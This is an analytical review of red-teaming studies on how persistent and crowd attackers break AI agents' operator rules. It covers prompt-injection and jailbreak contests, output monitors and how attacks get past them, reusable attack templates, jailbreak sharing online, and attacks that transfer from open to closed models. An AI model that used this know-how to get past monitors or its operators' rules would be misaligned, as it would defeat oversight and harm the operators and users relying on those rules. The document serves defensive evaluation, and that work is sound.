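The closest direct evidence comes from *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), an IBM study of customer-service agents. The agents had to follow an airline's or a shop's written policy while a simulated customer asked for something the policy prohibited, such as cancelling a non-cancellable ticket. "Ordinary" customers just pursued the request, while "strategic" ones had read the policy and planned how to get around it.

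Each attempt was a whole conversation of up to 30 turns. The customers could respond to the agent within a conversation but learned nothing from one conversation to the next. With GPT-4o playing both the agent and the customer, the share of cases in which the customer succeeded at least once was:

| Policy and customer | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, ordinary | 42.5% | 53.3% | 57.5% | 60.0% |
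| Airline, strategic | 70.0% | 79.2% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Shop, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shop, strategic | 2.5% | 4.4% | 5.8% | 6.7% |

The airline curves flatten quickly, as expected if the cases differ in difficulty. If every attempt had a 42.5% chance of success in every case, the ordinary customer would have succeeded at least once in 89% of cases after four attempts, but the observed figure was 60%. A Beta distribution matched to the results for one and two attempts predicts 63% for four, close to the observed 60%, although all these figures come from the same four conversations per case.

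Nakash and colleagues also tried reminding the agents of the relevant parts of the policy before every reply. Averaged over five models, this was the most effective of their three defences. But its advantage shrank as the strategic customer made more attempts, and the customer's success rate still exceeded 80% within four attempts. A test with one attempt per case would have overstated how useful the reminders were against someone prepared to try again.

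The estimates are imprecise because there were only 20 airline cases and 30 shop cases. A result of 12 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 81%. The shop's rule was a simple requirement to verify the customer's identity, which may be why GPT-4o followed it so much better. The models are also old, and four attempts are too few to show how the curve continues.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether agents would violate the policies of 44 simulated deployments when given attacks that had already worked in a public competition. One attack caused a violation in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attacks the figure approached 100% for most models. Each attempt used a different attack from a selected collection, so these rates apply to someone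 with a stock of proven attacks, and a person repeating the same failed request would succeed far less often.

Many testers already run each test several times, so they could obtain better curves without new rules. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for privacy in systems with several users, runs each scenario three times and counts a piece of information as leaked if it appears in any run. This measures success within three attempts, which is closer to what a persistent user could achieve than the average of the three.

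Rare failures take more runs to find. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilize after about 20 to 50 samples. This may be enough for prompts that fail fairly often. But a prompt with a 0.1% chance of failure would pass all 50 samples about 95% of the time, giving an estimated failure rate of zero. Over 1,000 attempts, the same prompt would have about a 63% chance of failing at least once.

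IH-Benchmark runs each scenario five times, which could give a short curve of success against attempts for a much larger set of rules, but McCauley and colleagues did not publish the share of scenarios in which a model failed at least once. GPT 5.4 scored 97.8% overall, so by the limits given earlier, that share could be anywhere from 2.2% to about 10.5%, with scenarios weighted as in the benchmark.

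## One model tested with fixed prompts and with persistent people

Most comparisons between fixed tests and persistent attackers vary the rules, graders or models as well as the attacker. An instruction-priority study that OpenAI published in March 2026 comes closer to varying only the attacker. Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Mini to keep its instruction priorities, then tested it and the original with fixed prompts and with paid people who revised their attacks as they went.

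### Training against an attacker

The trained version is called GPT-5 Mini-R. Each training task had a rule in a high-priority message, an empty slot for a lower-priority message, and a short program to check whether the reply followed the rule. Typical rules were to keep a PIN secret, to include a particular word in every reply, or to answer only in a certain data format. Some tasks combined up to six rules.

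Guo and colleagues deliberately kept the rules simple. If a rule is hard to follow, a failure may only mean that the model could not do the task, and an attacker can exploit this by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. They used programs to grade the answers because language models make mistakes as judges. In one of their examples, the system message allowed only three lower-case labels, a developer message asked for a capital letter, and the model correctly answered "positive", but the judge model marked it as a win for the attacker.

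During training, an automated attacker with no safety guardrails wrote a message in the empty slot and revised it by testing it on the current version of GPT-5 Mini. Guo and colleagues then sampled several replies to the final message and adjusted GPT-5 Mini's weights to favour those that followed the rule. The attacker's weights never changed, but its messages became harder to resist because it was testing them on a model that was improving.

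This resembles the adversarial training of image classifiers, but the attacker could use only the messages it came up with. A model that resists this attacker may still fail against a person who tries different ones.

Some tasks penalised the model for refusing harmless requests. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness on the fixed tests rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations from 77.3% to 61.3%, so a laboratory that compared only robustness would have picked the less helpful model.

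### Scores on fixed prompts

Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1% with training. The individual results varied a good deal:

| Fixed test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Password, system over user | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf Password, developer over user | 98% | 100% |
| Tutor Jailbreak, system over user | 96% | 99% |
| Tutor Jailbreak, developer over user | 97% | 99% |
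| TensorTrust, system over user | 86% | 94% |
| TensorTrust, developer over user | 76% | 91% |
| OpenAI conversations, developer over user | 83% | 95% |
| OpenAI conversations, system over developer | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |

Gandalf and TensorTrust come from online games in which players try to get past a model's instructions. The OpenAI conversations contain messages that people wrote to attack earlier OpenAI models, so those messages are a fixed set here.

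The tutoring results are encouraging because none of the training rules concerned tutoring. The training also made the model better at following a safety policy in the system message. With such a policy, GPT-5 Mini gave unsafe replies 6.6% of the time and GPT-5 Mini-R 0.7%. Training on PINs and banned words evidently taught the model something more general about which instructions take priority.

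The model scored close to the maximum on Gandalf even before the training, and a laboratory that used only Gandalf's system-over-user version would have concluded that the training made no difference.

The training made the model somewhat worse in ordinary use. On a private set of questions representative of ChatGPT conversations, its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%. A score meant to reflect users' preferences in style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Results on science and mathematics tests hardly changed. OpenAI's announcement listed all these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", while Guo and colleagues call the first two slight regressions. An operator might accept such a loss to get a tutor that keeps its rule, but the loss would also affect pupils who never try to break the rule.

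### What 127 paid attackers achieved

For the human test, Guo and colleagues hired 127 remote workers in the United States. About half had a bachelor's degree, and the rest ranged from high school graduates to people with PhDs. Each worker was to attack ten combinations of a system and a type of rule, with a different type of rule each time. The systems were GPT-5 Mini, GPT-5 Mini-R, and GPT-5 Mini-R with an output monitor, a second copy of the model that checked each reply.

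Because successful attackers split the bounty for each combination, a target that few people could break paid each of them more, and workers had a reason to keep their methods to themselves. In the results below, a "task" is one worker's attack on one combination:

| System | Tasks | Average attempts per task | Tasks in which the worker succeeded | Reported success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
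| GPT-5 Mini | 271 | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R | 265 | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini-R with monitor | 268 | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The training worked against people as well as fixed prompts. The drop from 36.2% to 11.7% is far too large to be due to chance, and it may understate the benefit because workers made more attempts against the trained model.

The two kinds of test showed surprisingly similar relative reductions. Failures on the benchmarks fell by 63%, from 15.9% to 5.9%, and workers' successes fell by 68%. Part of this agreement may be luck, since reductions on individual benchmarks ranged from zero to 100%. Guo and colleagues also describe the 16 benchmarks as including "human red-teaming" but don't list them, so the average may include the human test.

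A fairer comparison uses fixed attacks on the same kinds of task that the workers attacked. Guo and colleagues tried three sets: messages that impersonate a higher authority, messages from a model trained to write attacks, and messages saved from an earlier exercise with human attackers. They report significant gains for GPT-5 Mini-R against all three. The fixed tests therefore correctly identified it as the more robust model, which is what a developer choosing between two versions most needs to know.

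They were a much poorer guide to how often a determined person would succeed. A benchmark average of 94.1% doesn't indicate that a paid worker, given around 50 attempts, would get the model to break a rule in about one task in nine. The workers succeeded this often because they kept trying, not because their messages were especially effective. Their attempts on GPT-5 Mini-R succeeded 0.4% of the time on average, while benchmark prompts made it fail 5.9% of the time on average. The rules differ, so the ratio means little, but it makes sense that prompts chosen for a difficult benchmark would be harder to resist than a person's first few guesses.

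These rates are presumably for kinds of rule that GPT-5 Mini-R had practised, since the training data contain exactly 19 kinds of single rule and the workers attacked 19 types of task. An operator's rule about tutoring was not among those kinds. The results also cover only 804 tasks, although 127 workers with ten each would make 1,270, and Guo and colleagues do not explain the difference. The bounty discouraged sharing, so the rates describe people working alone. A group has a better chance of finding at least one way past a rule.

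### Comparing the workers with independent attempts

If every attempt had the same chance of success and did not depend on the others, the reported rates per attempt would be enough to predict the success rate per task. For GPT-5 Mini, a 1.5% chance over 33 attempts gives

1 − (1 − 0.015)³³ ≈ 39%

The same calculation gives 19% for GPT-5 Mini-R, which is higher than the measured 11.7% by more than rounding can explain. With the monitor, it gives 8%, close to the measured 7.1%. The earlier prediction is also close to its measured rate of 36.2%.

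The calculation cannot show whether the workers gained anything from revising their attacks, because the average rate per attempt already includes any benefit from revision. If workers started at 0.1% and improved to 2%, the table would show only the average.

Several things could make the prediction too high. Some rules were probably much harder to break than others, and for the same average success rate per attempt, that variation lowers the chance of success over many attempts. Workers also differed in persistence, and someone who makes 200 attempts raises the overall success rate less than someone who gives up after five lowers it. These effects could hide a real gain from learning.

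If each successful task contributed one success, GPT-5 Mini would have about 98 successes in roughly 8,900 attempts, or 1.1% per attempt, and GPT-5 Mini-R would have 0.2%. The reported rates are higher, at 1.5% and 0.4%. Workers may have continued after succeeding, or Guo and colleagues may have averaged the rates for individual tasks, which gives quick successes more weight. They do not define the rate, so the comparison with independent attempts is only rough.

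A later OpenAI experiment is a better test of whether revision helps. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used the IH-Challenge tasks to compare two ways of attacking a GPT-5-series model with the same number of queries. The attacking model either made independent attempts or saw the result of each attempt before writing the next. The sequential attacks succeeded on more tasks, and their advantage grew with the number of queries. The attacker was a language model, so the advantage may be larger or smaller for people, but the tasks involved the same kind of operator rule that the 127 workers attacked.

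### A monitor that looked better against people

The output monitor rates from 1 to 5 how confident it is that a reply followed the instruction hierarchy. Guo and colleagues first tried it on the fixed tests, along with four other additions:

- repeating the higher-priority instruction after the user's message
- explaining the priority order in the system message
- having a second copy of the model rewrite the reply
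- drawing four replies and having a second copy choose the best.

Most of these additions helped the original GPT-5 Mini. With GPT-5 Mini-R, small gains in robustness came with larger losses in capability, and some additions reduced both. Guo and colleagues concluded that an output monitor may not be effective against fixed attacks. A developer with only these results could reasonably have left the monitor out.

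The workers had a success rate of 7.1% against the monitored system, compared with 11.7% against the unmonitored one. The monitor could only block replies in this test, so it could not have turned a failed message into a successful one, but how much it helped is uncertain. The two rates correspond to about 19 and 31 successes, and a gap this size would appear by chance around 7% of the time if the systems were equally robust. Workers also made fewer attempts against the monitored system. If they had made 52 on average instead of 43, their success rate might have been nearer 8.6%.

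Guo and colleagues also tested the monitor against an attacking program, a version of GPT-5 with its safety guardrails removed that they trained to break the rules in the IH-Challenge tasks. The monitor lowered the attacker's success rate on all three groups of tasks they tried and slowed its progress considerably. Together, the two results are fairly good evidence that the monitor helps more than the fixed tests indicated.

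One likely reason is that GPT-5 Mini-R already resisted most of the fixed prompts, which left few failures for a monitor to catch. An adaptive attacker keeps producing new failures for the monitor to catch, and succeeds only with a message that makes the model break the rule in a way the monitor does not recognise.

Fixed tests can also overvalue monitors. The monitor that Kariyappa and Suh tried on GPT-5.3 looked better on fixed prompts than under adaptive attack, perhaps because the model failed those prompts often enough to give the monitor plenty to correct. Whether a fixed test overstates or understates a defence's value seems to depend partly on how often the undefended model fails the test.

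A monitor also has drawbacks that the human test did not measure. Kariyappa and Suh checked theirs on ordinary requests that broke no rule. The output monitor never wrongly flagged these requests on GPT-5.3, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 it wrongly flagged 14% of rule-following requests and 21% of safety requests. On another model, it increased the median reply time by 48% because it had to wait for the draft. A pupil who only wants a hint would notice the delay, and perhaps the false alarms.

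### An attacker that kept improving

The trained attacker is a useful check on the human results because it could apply what it learned on one task to the next. It received a reward whenever the grading program found that GPT-5 Mini-R had broken a rule, while GPT-5 Mini-R stayed fixed. The attacker's success rate started low and rose steadily during training, and the monitor slowed this rise but did not stop it. The workers' 11.7% is therefore better read as what these people achieved with this much effort than as a limit on what an attacker could achieve.

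Some of that climb may reflect weaknesses in the graders. Wallace and colleagues report that attacking models trained on similar tasks commonly exploit ambiguous rules. In one case, a rule banned pictograms and a user asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counted as a violation, though an operator probably would not. Guo and colleagues reviewed their graders by hand, but an attacker rewarded only for the grading program's verdict will tend to find whatever errors remain, and people working for a bounty have a similar incentive.

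OpenAI has since trained an attacker, GPT-Red, together with the defender, so that each has to adapt as the other improves. When GPT-Red and people both tried to plant instructions that GPT-5.1 would follow, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. The result concerns only planted instructions, but it suggests that human attackers may no longer provide the hardest test available.

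OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are attacks on higher-priority instructions made through the chat itself. If attempts are independent, this per-attempt rate implies that the chance of at least one success is at most about 2.6% in 52 attempts and 39% in 1,000. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, so the 0.05% figure is a better guide to familiar attacks than to new ones.

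An early version of GPT-Red found a new kind of attack, in which text imitating a model's own reasoning could make the model break its rules. GPT-5.1 had already been trained substantially to follow the instruction hierarchy, but it resisted only 5.2% of a set of these attacks. GPT-5.6, whose training included GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

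## How the number of attackers and the sharing of techniques change the result

The paid workers who broke GPT-5 Mini-R's rules in 11.7% of tasks had a reason to keep their methods secret, but pupils using a maths tutor don't. If one pupil finds a message that makes the tutor give the answer, the whole class may have it by the evening. An estimate of how often users will break a public chatbot's rules therefore has to allow for how many people try and how much they share their methods.

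### Submissions, people and rules

Suppose 20 pupils each make 50 attempts, spread over five of the operator's rules. Two pupils succeed, once each, on different rules. The success rate is 0.2% if the operator counts attempts (2 of 1,000), 10% if it counts pupils (2 of 20) and 40% if it counts rules (2 of 5). All three figures are correct, but a report that gives only the first makes the tutor look very safe.

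These figures can differ widely, as they did in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran alongside their automated attacks. More than 500 people tried to hijack an AI agent with planted instructions in scenarios from AgentDojo. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether a defence was active. A submission counted only if the agent carried out the planted instruction and also finished the user's original task.

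Nasr and colleagues report that fewer than 5% of submissions succeeded in 18 of 30 pairings of a model with a defence. They also compared people with their automated search on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence that both had attacked. For each combination, at least one person succeeded. Only three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, compared with 69% for the search, which did better than the other two.

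The group had a large advantage over the search, which ran only once on each scenario, while the figure for people combines the efforts of up to several hundred. Nasr and colleagues describe people as more efficient because they needed fewer queries, but that count appears to be per person, so 200 people sending 50 messages each would count as 50 queries rather than 10,000.

The share of successful submissions is also a poor measure of a defence. In 17 of the 30 pairings, it was higher with the defence than without it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, it rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organisers added PromptGuard, a detector that can only block attacks. A likely explanation is that the contest paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge. This gave people who had already broken a challenge a reason to keep submitting shorter versions, and many of those would have worked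 too.

### Seventeen attackers

How much a crowd adds depends on whether its members succeed on the same rules. Suppose 17 people attack each rule and, on average, each person breaks 11.7% of the rules. If everyone has the same chance against every rule and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one person breaks a given rule is

1 − (1 − 0.117)¹⁷ ≈ 88%

Now suppose that 11.7% of the rules are so weak that anyone can break them, and that nobody can break the others. Each person still breaks 11.7% of the rules, but all 17 people together break no more than that.

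Real rules rarely differ in difficulty so neatly. The earlier formula for S(k), the share of rules that break within k attempts, also works for a random group if k is the number of people and pᵢ is the share of people who can break rule i. Suppose pᵢ is 90% for one rule in ten and 3% for the rest. The average person still breaks 11.7% of the rules. A group of 17 breaks 46% of them, and a group of 100 breaks 96%.

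Differences in skill also make results vary more from group to group. Suppose 11.7% of people are experts who can break any rule, and everyone else always fails. A random group of 17 has an 88% chance of including an expert, so the average result is the same as if successes were independent. But each group breaks either every rule or none, depending on whether it includes an expert. In practice, rules also differ in difficulty. Nearly anyone can break the weakest rules, while a hard rule holds until the group is large enough to include one of the few people who can break it. Most real groups should therefore break between 11.7% and 88% of the rules, and a test with a handful of attackers is weak evidence about the hardest ones.

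Copying also reduces how much each extra person adds to the search for weaknesses. Seventeen pupils who all try the same trick from a website are not much more likely to find a new weakness than one pupil who tries it several times.

### What public contests have found

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an early contest in which over 2,800 people wrote more than 600,000 prompts against three models that are now obsolete. Each of ten challenges gave the model a job, such as translation, and contestants had to make it output a set phrase or reveal a hidden key. On the practice page, 7.7% of prompts succeeded, compared with 83.2% of those entered for scoring, presumably because most of the entered prompts had already worked on the practice page. Contestants solved nine of the challenges within the first few days, but nobody solved the tenth,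 which accepted only emojis.

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) counted teams as well as submissions. Contestants wrote emails intended to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. They could not see the assistant's reply but learned which steps of the attack had worked. In the first phase, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions, and about 0.8% succeeded.

Far more than 0.8% of teams succeeded. The first column of figures below covers the level on which the attack had to extract a number from another email, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant. The second covers all four levels and both models in the contest, and includes only teams that eventually succeeded:

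| Detector | Share of teams that succeeded | Average submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |

TaskTracker looks for changes in a model's internal activity after the model reads an email. When all the defences ran together, 17% of teams succeeded. Teams varied widely around the averages in the last column. For the text classifier, the standard deviation was 426, nearly five times the average, so a few teams must have needed far more submissions than most.

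In the second phase, the organisers strengthened the defences, and no team got past all of them together on GPT-4o mini. A large group of attackers does not always succeed, although this phase was shorter and drew only about a quarter as many submissions. Strict detection also inconveniences ordinary users. When Abdelnabi and colleagues tried a combination of the contest's detectors on 1,000 real business emails, it wrongly flagged 10% of them.

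Gandalf and TensorTrust, the online games behind some of the fixed tests of GPT-5 Mini, have produced similar collections of attacks. Gandalf alone has produced about 279,000 published attacks.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the largest contest, held on Gray Swan's public platform in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, but contestants eventually produced all 44 forbidden behaviours on every model. The average success rate by session was 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat and 27.1% for planted instructions. The direct attacks are closer to the situation of a pupil talking to a tutor.

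A later Gray Swan contest tested only planted instructions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. To succeed in most scenarios, an attack also had to leave no sign of itself in the agent's final reply to the user. Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of those that contestants chose to send for judging.

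Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but contestants still broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. At that rate, they would have broken about 30 if they had spread their attempts evenly and every scenario had been equally hard. Some of the gap may come from uneven effort, but it would also appear if a few scenarios were much weaker than the rest. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, and contestants broke all 37 scenarios.

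Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has organised a three-week bug bounty on agent software that companies use in production. The bounty may be a better guide to deployed systems than the original contest, because Dziemian and colleagues had asked vendors in that contest to switch off the filters that some of them normally add.

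### A few people and a few templates

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of attempts and about the same share of successes. They averaged nearly 4,800 attempts each, compared with about 80 for the other participants. The similar shares suggest that they had more successes mainly because they made more attempts, although the 50 people with the most attempts may not be the same as the 50 with the most successes. Either way, the contest's overall success rate mostly reflects the attempts of 50 people.

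One person's technique can also work on many targets. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that had succeeded in at least three scenarios. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all from one person, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Successes on two of the models rose sharply around the time contestants discovered templates of this kind.

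However, such general templates were unusual. The five groups contained 117 attacks, compared with 2,679 in the collection that Dziemian and colleagues kept for further testing. Most of the other attacks were probably more closely tailored to a scenario, or at least worded differently each time.

The earlier Gray Swan contest also produced a template that attackers could reuse for each target by changing only the request. It worked on 58% of the forbidden behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% with Llama 3.3 70B. Both models are old, but the example shows that once someone has broken one rule, breaking a second or third can take little extra work.

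Attacks written for one task can also keep most of their effectiveness on another. Abdelnabi and colleagues took successful emails from their contest and placed them in data that a simple coding agent had to analyse. The unchanged emails succeeded 37% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 58% when the same model acted as an email assistant.

A description of successful techniques can be enough to produce new attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 summarise the methods that worked in the second phase and write 500 new emails from the summary. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4 Mini and 10 on GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.4 received no feedback on its attempts. An operator who blocks only the exact wording of known attacks would miss emails like these.

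### What sharing adds

Sharing mainly increases the number of people who succeed, because someone has to break a rule before there is anything to share. For a single rule, let q be the share of people who would break it on their own. Suppose a share s of the others receive a prompt that has already worked, and that it works for each of them with probability r. The share of people who succeed is then

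q + (1 − q)sr

If q is 11.7% and both s and r are 50%, this comes to about 34%, nearly three times as many people as without sharing. An r of 50% is reasonable for an attack that has worked once, because when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Someone who pastes in the prompt several times has a higher chance of success than r.

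Sharing can also raise the number of broken rules if a method for breaking one rule gives people ideas for breaking others. Some HackAPrompt teams built their own tools to share prompts among members.

### How shared prompts spread

The most detailed evidence on online sharing comes from *Do Anything Now* (2023), in which Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that had appeared over about a year on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They traced the prompts to 803 accounts. Of these, 79% had shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept improving and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

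Shen and colleagues sorted the prompts into 131 families of similar text. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these smaller families came from an average of two accounts over 42 days. The larger families came from an average of 24 accounts over 208 days. The researchers suggest that once people know a prompt works, they share it and write variants of it.

Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked each other not to post it publicly in case developers noticed. Friends in a class could share a prompt much faster. The figures count posts, not readers, and thousands of people may read a prompt that appears only once.

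### How long shared prompts last

The same study shows that popular jailbreaks could keep working for months. Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, using questions that OpenAI's policy did not allow the model to answer. The last column shows how often the model answered the same questions without a jailbreak:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | With a shared jailbreak | Question asked plainly |
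|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% | 41.0% |
| June 2023 | 67.1% | 41.3% |
| November 2023 | 10.3% | 41.6% |

By November, using one of these prompts worked less often than asking directly. The November version refused to add 1 and 1 when the request included a jailbreak it had learned to reject, which suggests that OpenAI had added a safeguard aimed at the prompts. Small changes in wording raised the average success rate back to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and people usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to exceed the original prompt's reduced success rate.

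OpenAI's fix therefore came between the June and November versions, although several of the families had circulated since the start of the year. This is a rough estimate for one model in 2023, so it is weak evidence of how quickly developers respond now that companies such as OpenAI run automated attackers to find weaknesses first.

A separate detector is easier to update than a model, so an operator does not have to wait for a new model. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of chatbot data from 2023 and tested it on the following months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining it every week on its own earlier labels kept the miss rate at 0.3%, with 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged.

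Piet and colleagues conclude that general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up. They estimated the popularity of prompts from votes on a jailbreak website and assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. The result is therefore encouraging for defending against people who copy known jailbreaks, but not against people who write new ones to get past the detector.

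In the second phase of their contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues blocked the attacks from the first phase and close paraphrases of them, so copying no longer worked and contestants wrote new attacks. The original text classifier caught 42.5% of the new attacks, compared with 60.4% of the earlier ones. A version of TaskTracker built on the Phi-4 model caught 99.8% of the new attacks, compared with 88.1% of the earlier ones. The new attacks were evidently harder to recognise from their text, but not from their effect on a model.

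More recent evidence suggests that prompts posted online have become much less effective. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports success rates of 2.8% for attacks found on Discord, 2.1% on Reddit and 1.3% on GitHub. These rates are not directly comparable with the GPT-3.5 results because the models and tests differ. But a pupil who copies a random jailbreak from a forum is now likely to fail, at least on the first try.

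### Contest players and ordinary users

People who enter these contests are a selected group who compete for money, have plenty of time and don't have to worry about the operator closing their accounts. In the email contest, failed attempts carried no penalty. Dziemian and colleagues also showed contestants the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, information a real attacker would have to find out or guess. They warn against reading their success rates as a measure of security in real deployments.

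Trying to break a chatbot's rules is fairly common. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a survey of chatbot users, 168 men and 60 women said they had tried a jailbreak. The survey's percentages imply a sample of about 900 people, so roughly a quarter had tried. Many of those who tried wanted to explore the chatbot's limits, amuse themselves or get information it had refused to give.

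Most attackers probably do not try very hard. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) finds that jailbreak attempts in real conversations are no more complex than ordinary messages, and that users' strategies have stayed much the same over time while chatbots' replies have become less toxic. The paper interprets this as a sign that defences are improving faster than attacks. However, simple messages can still work. Many successful emails in Abdelnabi and colleagues' contest read like ordinary office correspondence.

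Planted instructions on real websites also seem much weaker than the best contest entries. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested examples found on public web pages. They succeeded in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%) on closed models and in 4.2% of trials on small models.

However, contests may understate the danger from a crowd, because prizes for being first or for the shortest prompt discourage people from publishing what they find until the contest is over. A pupil who gets past the tutor loses nothing by telling friends, and the friends need no skill to use the message. So for the tutor's operator, a contest is a better guide to whether someone will find a weakness than to how many people will then use it.

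## Whether attacks found on open-weight models work on closed ones

Several developers, including Meta and OpenAI, publish the weights of some of their models. Anyone with suitable hardware can download one of these models, attack it in private, and then try the attacks that work on a closed model, whose weights the developer does not publish. How much this helps an attacker depends on how well attacks transfer from one model to the other.

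### Practising offline

Suppose the maths tutor allows each pupil 20 messages a day. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. Their training schedule works out at about 99,000 messages to the target, which would take more than 13 years at 20 a day. An attacker who trains against a downloaded model has no message limit and no account to be suspended, so the tutor's limit restricts only the attempts made on the tutor itself, not the attacker's total effort.

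Attacks that transfer poorly can still be very useful to someone who can send only a few messages. A pupil whose own guesses work 0.1% of the time has a 2% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. With prepared attacks that work 5% of the time, the chance is 64%.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* raised this worry in 2019 about language systems that came before chatbots. It pointed out that an attack that works on any input requires no access to the target when someone uses it, and that its inventor can share it with anyone.

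Offline practice takes computing power, though only one person in a group has to do it. Wen and colleagues used a server with Nvidia H200 chips. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) let each search in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* run for up to 24 hours, and argued that this was more computing than an average attacker has.

An attacker who knows which closed model the tutor uses can also buy access to that model from its developer and practice attacks on it there. The tutor's operator would not see these attempts, but the developer would see them and could close the account.

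### The claim of 2023

The best-known evidence that attacks transfer from open-weight models to closed ones concerns optimised strings of characters. A program uses a model's weights to select these strings, which are often meaningless to a reader, so that the model is more likely to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 25 harmful requests to make attack strings on four open models, two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco. They then added the strings to 388 other harmful requests and sent the combined prompts to closed models. The strings were meant to overcome each model's trained refusal of harmful requests, not an operator's rule.

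| Closed model | Request alone | Best string from Vicuna | String from Vicuna and Guanaco | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The results in the last column are for up to four attempts at each request on the GPT and Claude models. PaLM 2 had a harder test, because Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies for each string and counted a success if any complied.

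These results alarmed people because the attacker had never seen the closed models' weights and needed only a few messages. But success varied between models from the start. The same strings that made GPT-3.5 comply with most requests almost never worked on Claude 2. Adding Guanaco to the practice models raised the success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but slightly lowered it on GPT-4.

### Where strings failed to transfer

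Meade and colleagues repeated the method on 13 open models. They made three strings for each combination of practice models and measured how much each string raised the rate of harmful replies, using one reply per request. These attacks also targeted safety refusals.

Attack strings made on the Vicuna and Guanaco models worked on a few other models and failed on many. On Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B, the average increase in attack success was zero. Developers had trained all three with preference optimisation, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. The strings transferred more easily to models that had only learned to copy examples of good replies. Some of those models refused plain harmful requests almost as reliably, so a fixed test of plain requests would have missed the difference.

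Attacks did not transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. But the strings made on the 13B version raised the rate of harmful replies on that model by only four percentage points. They had little effect to transfer, so this failure is weaker evidence against transfer than it first appears.

Meade and colleagues reproduced the successful transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They put little weight on either result, because a company can patch its model without announcing it, and outsiders do not know what filters or system prompts it uses. A patch is quite possible, since Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary findings with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing.

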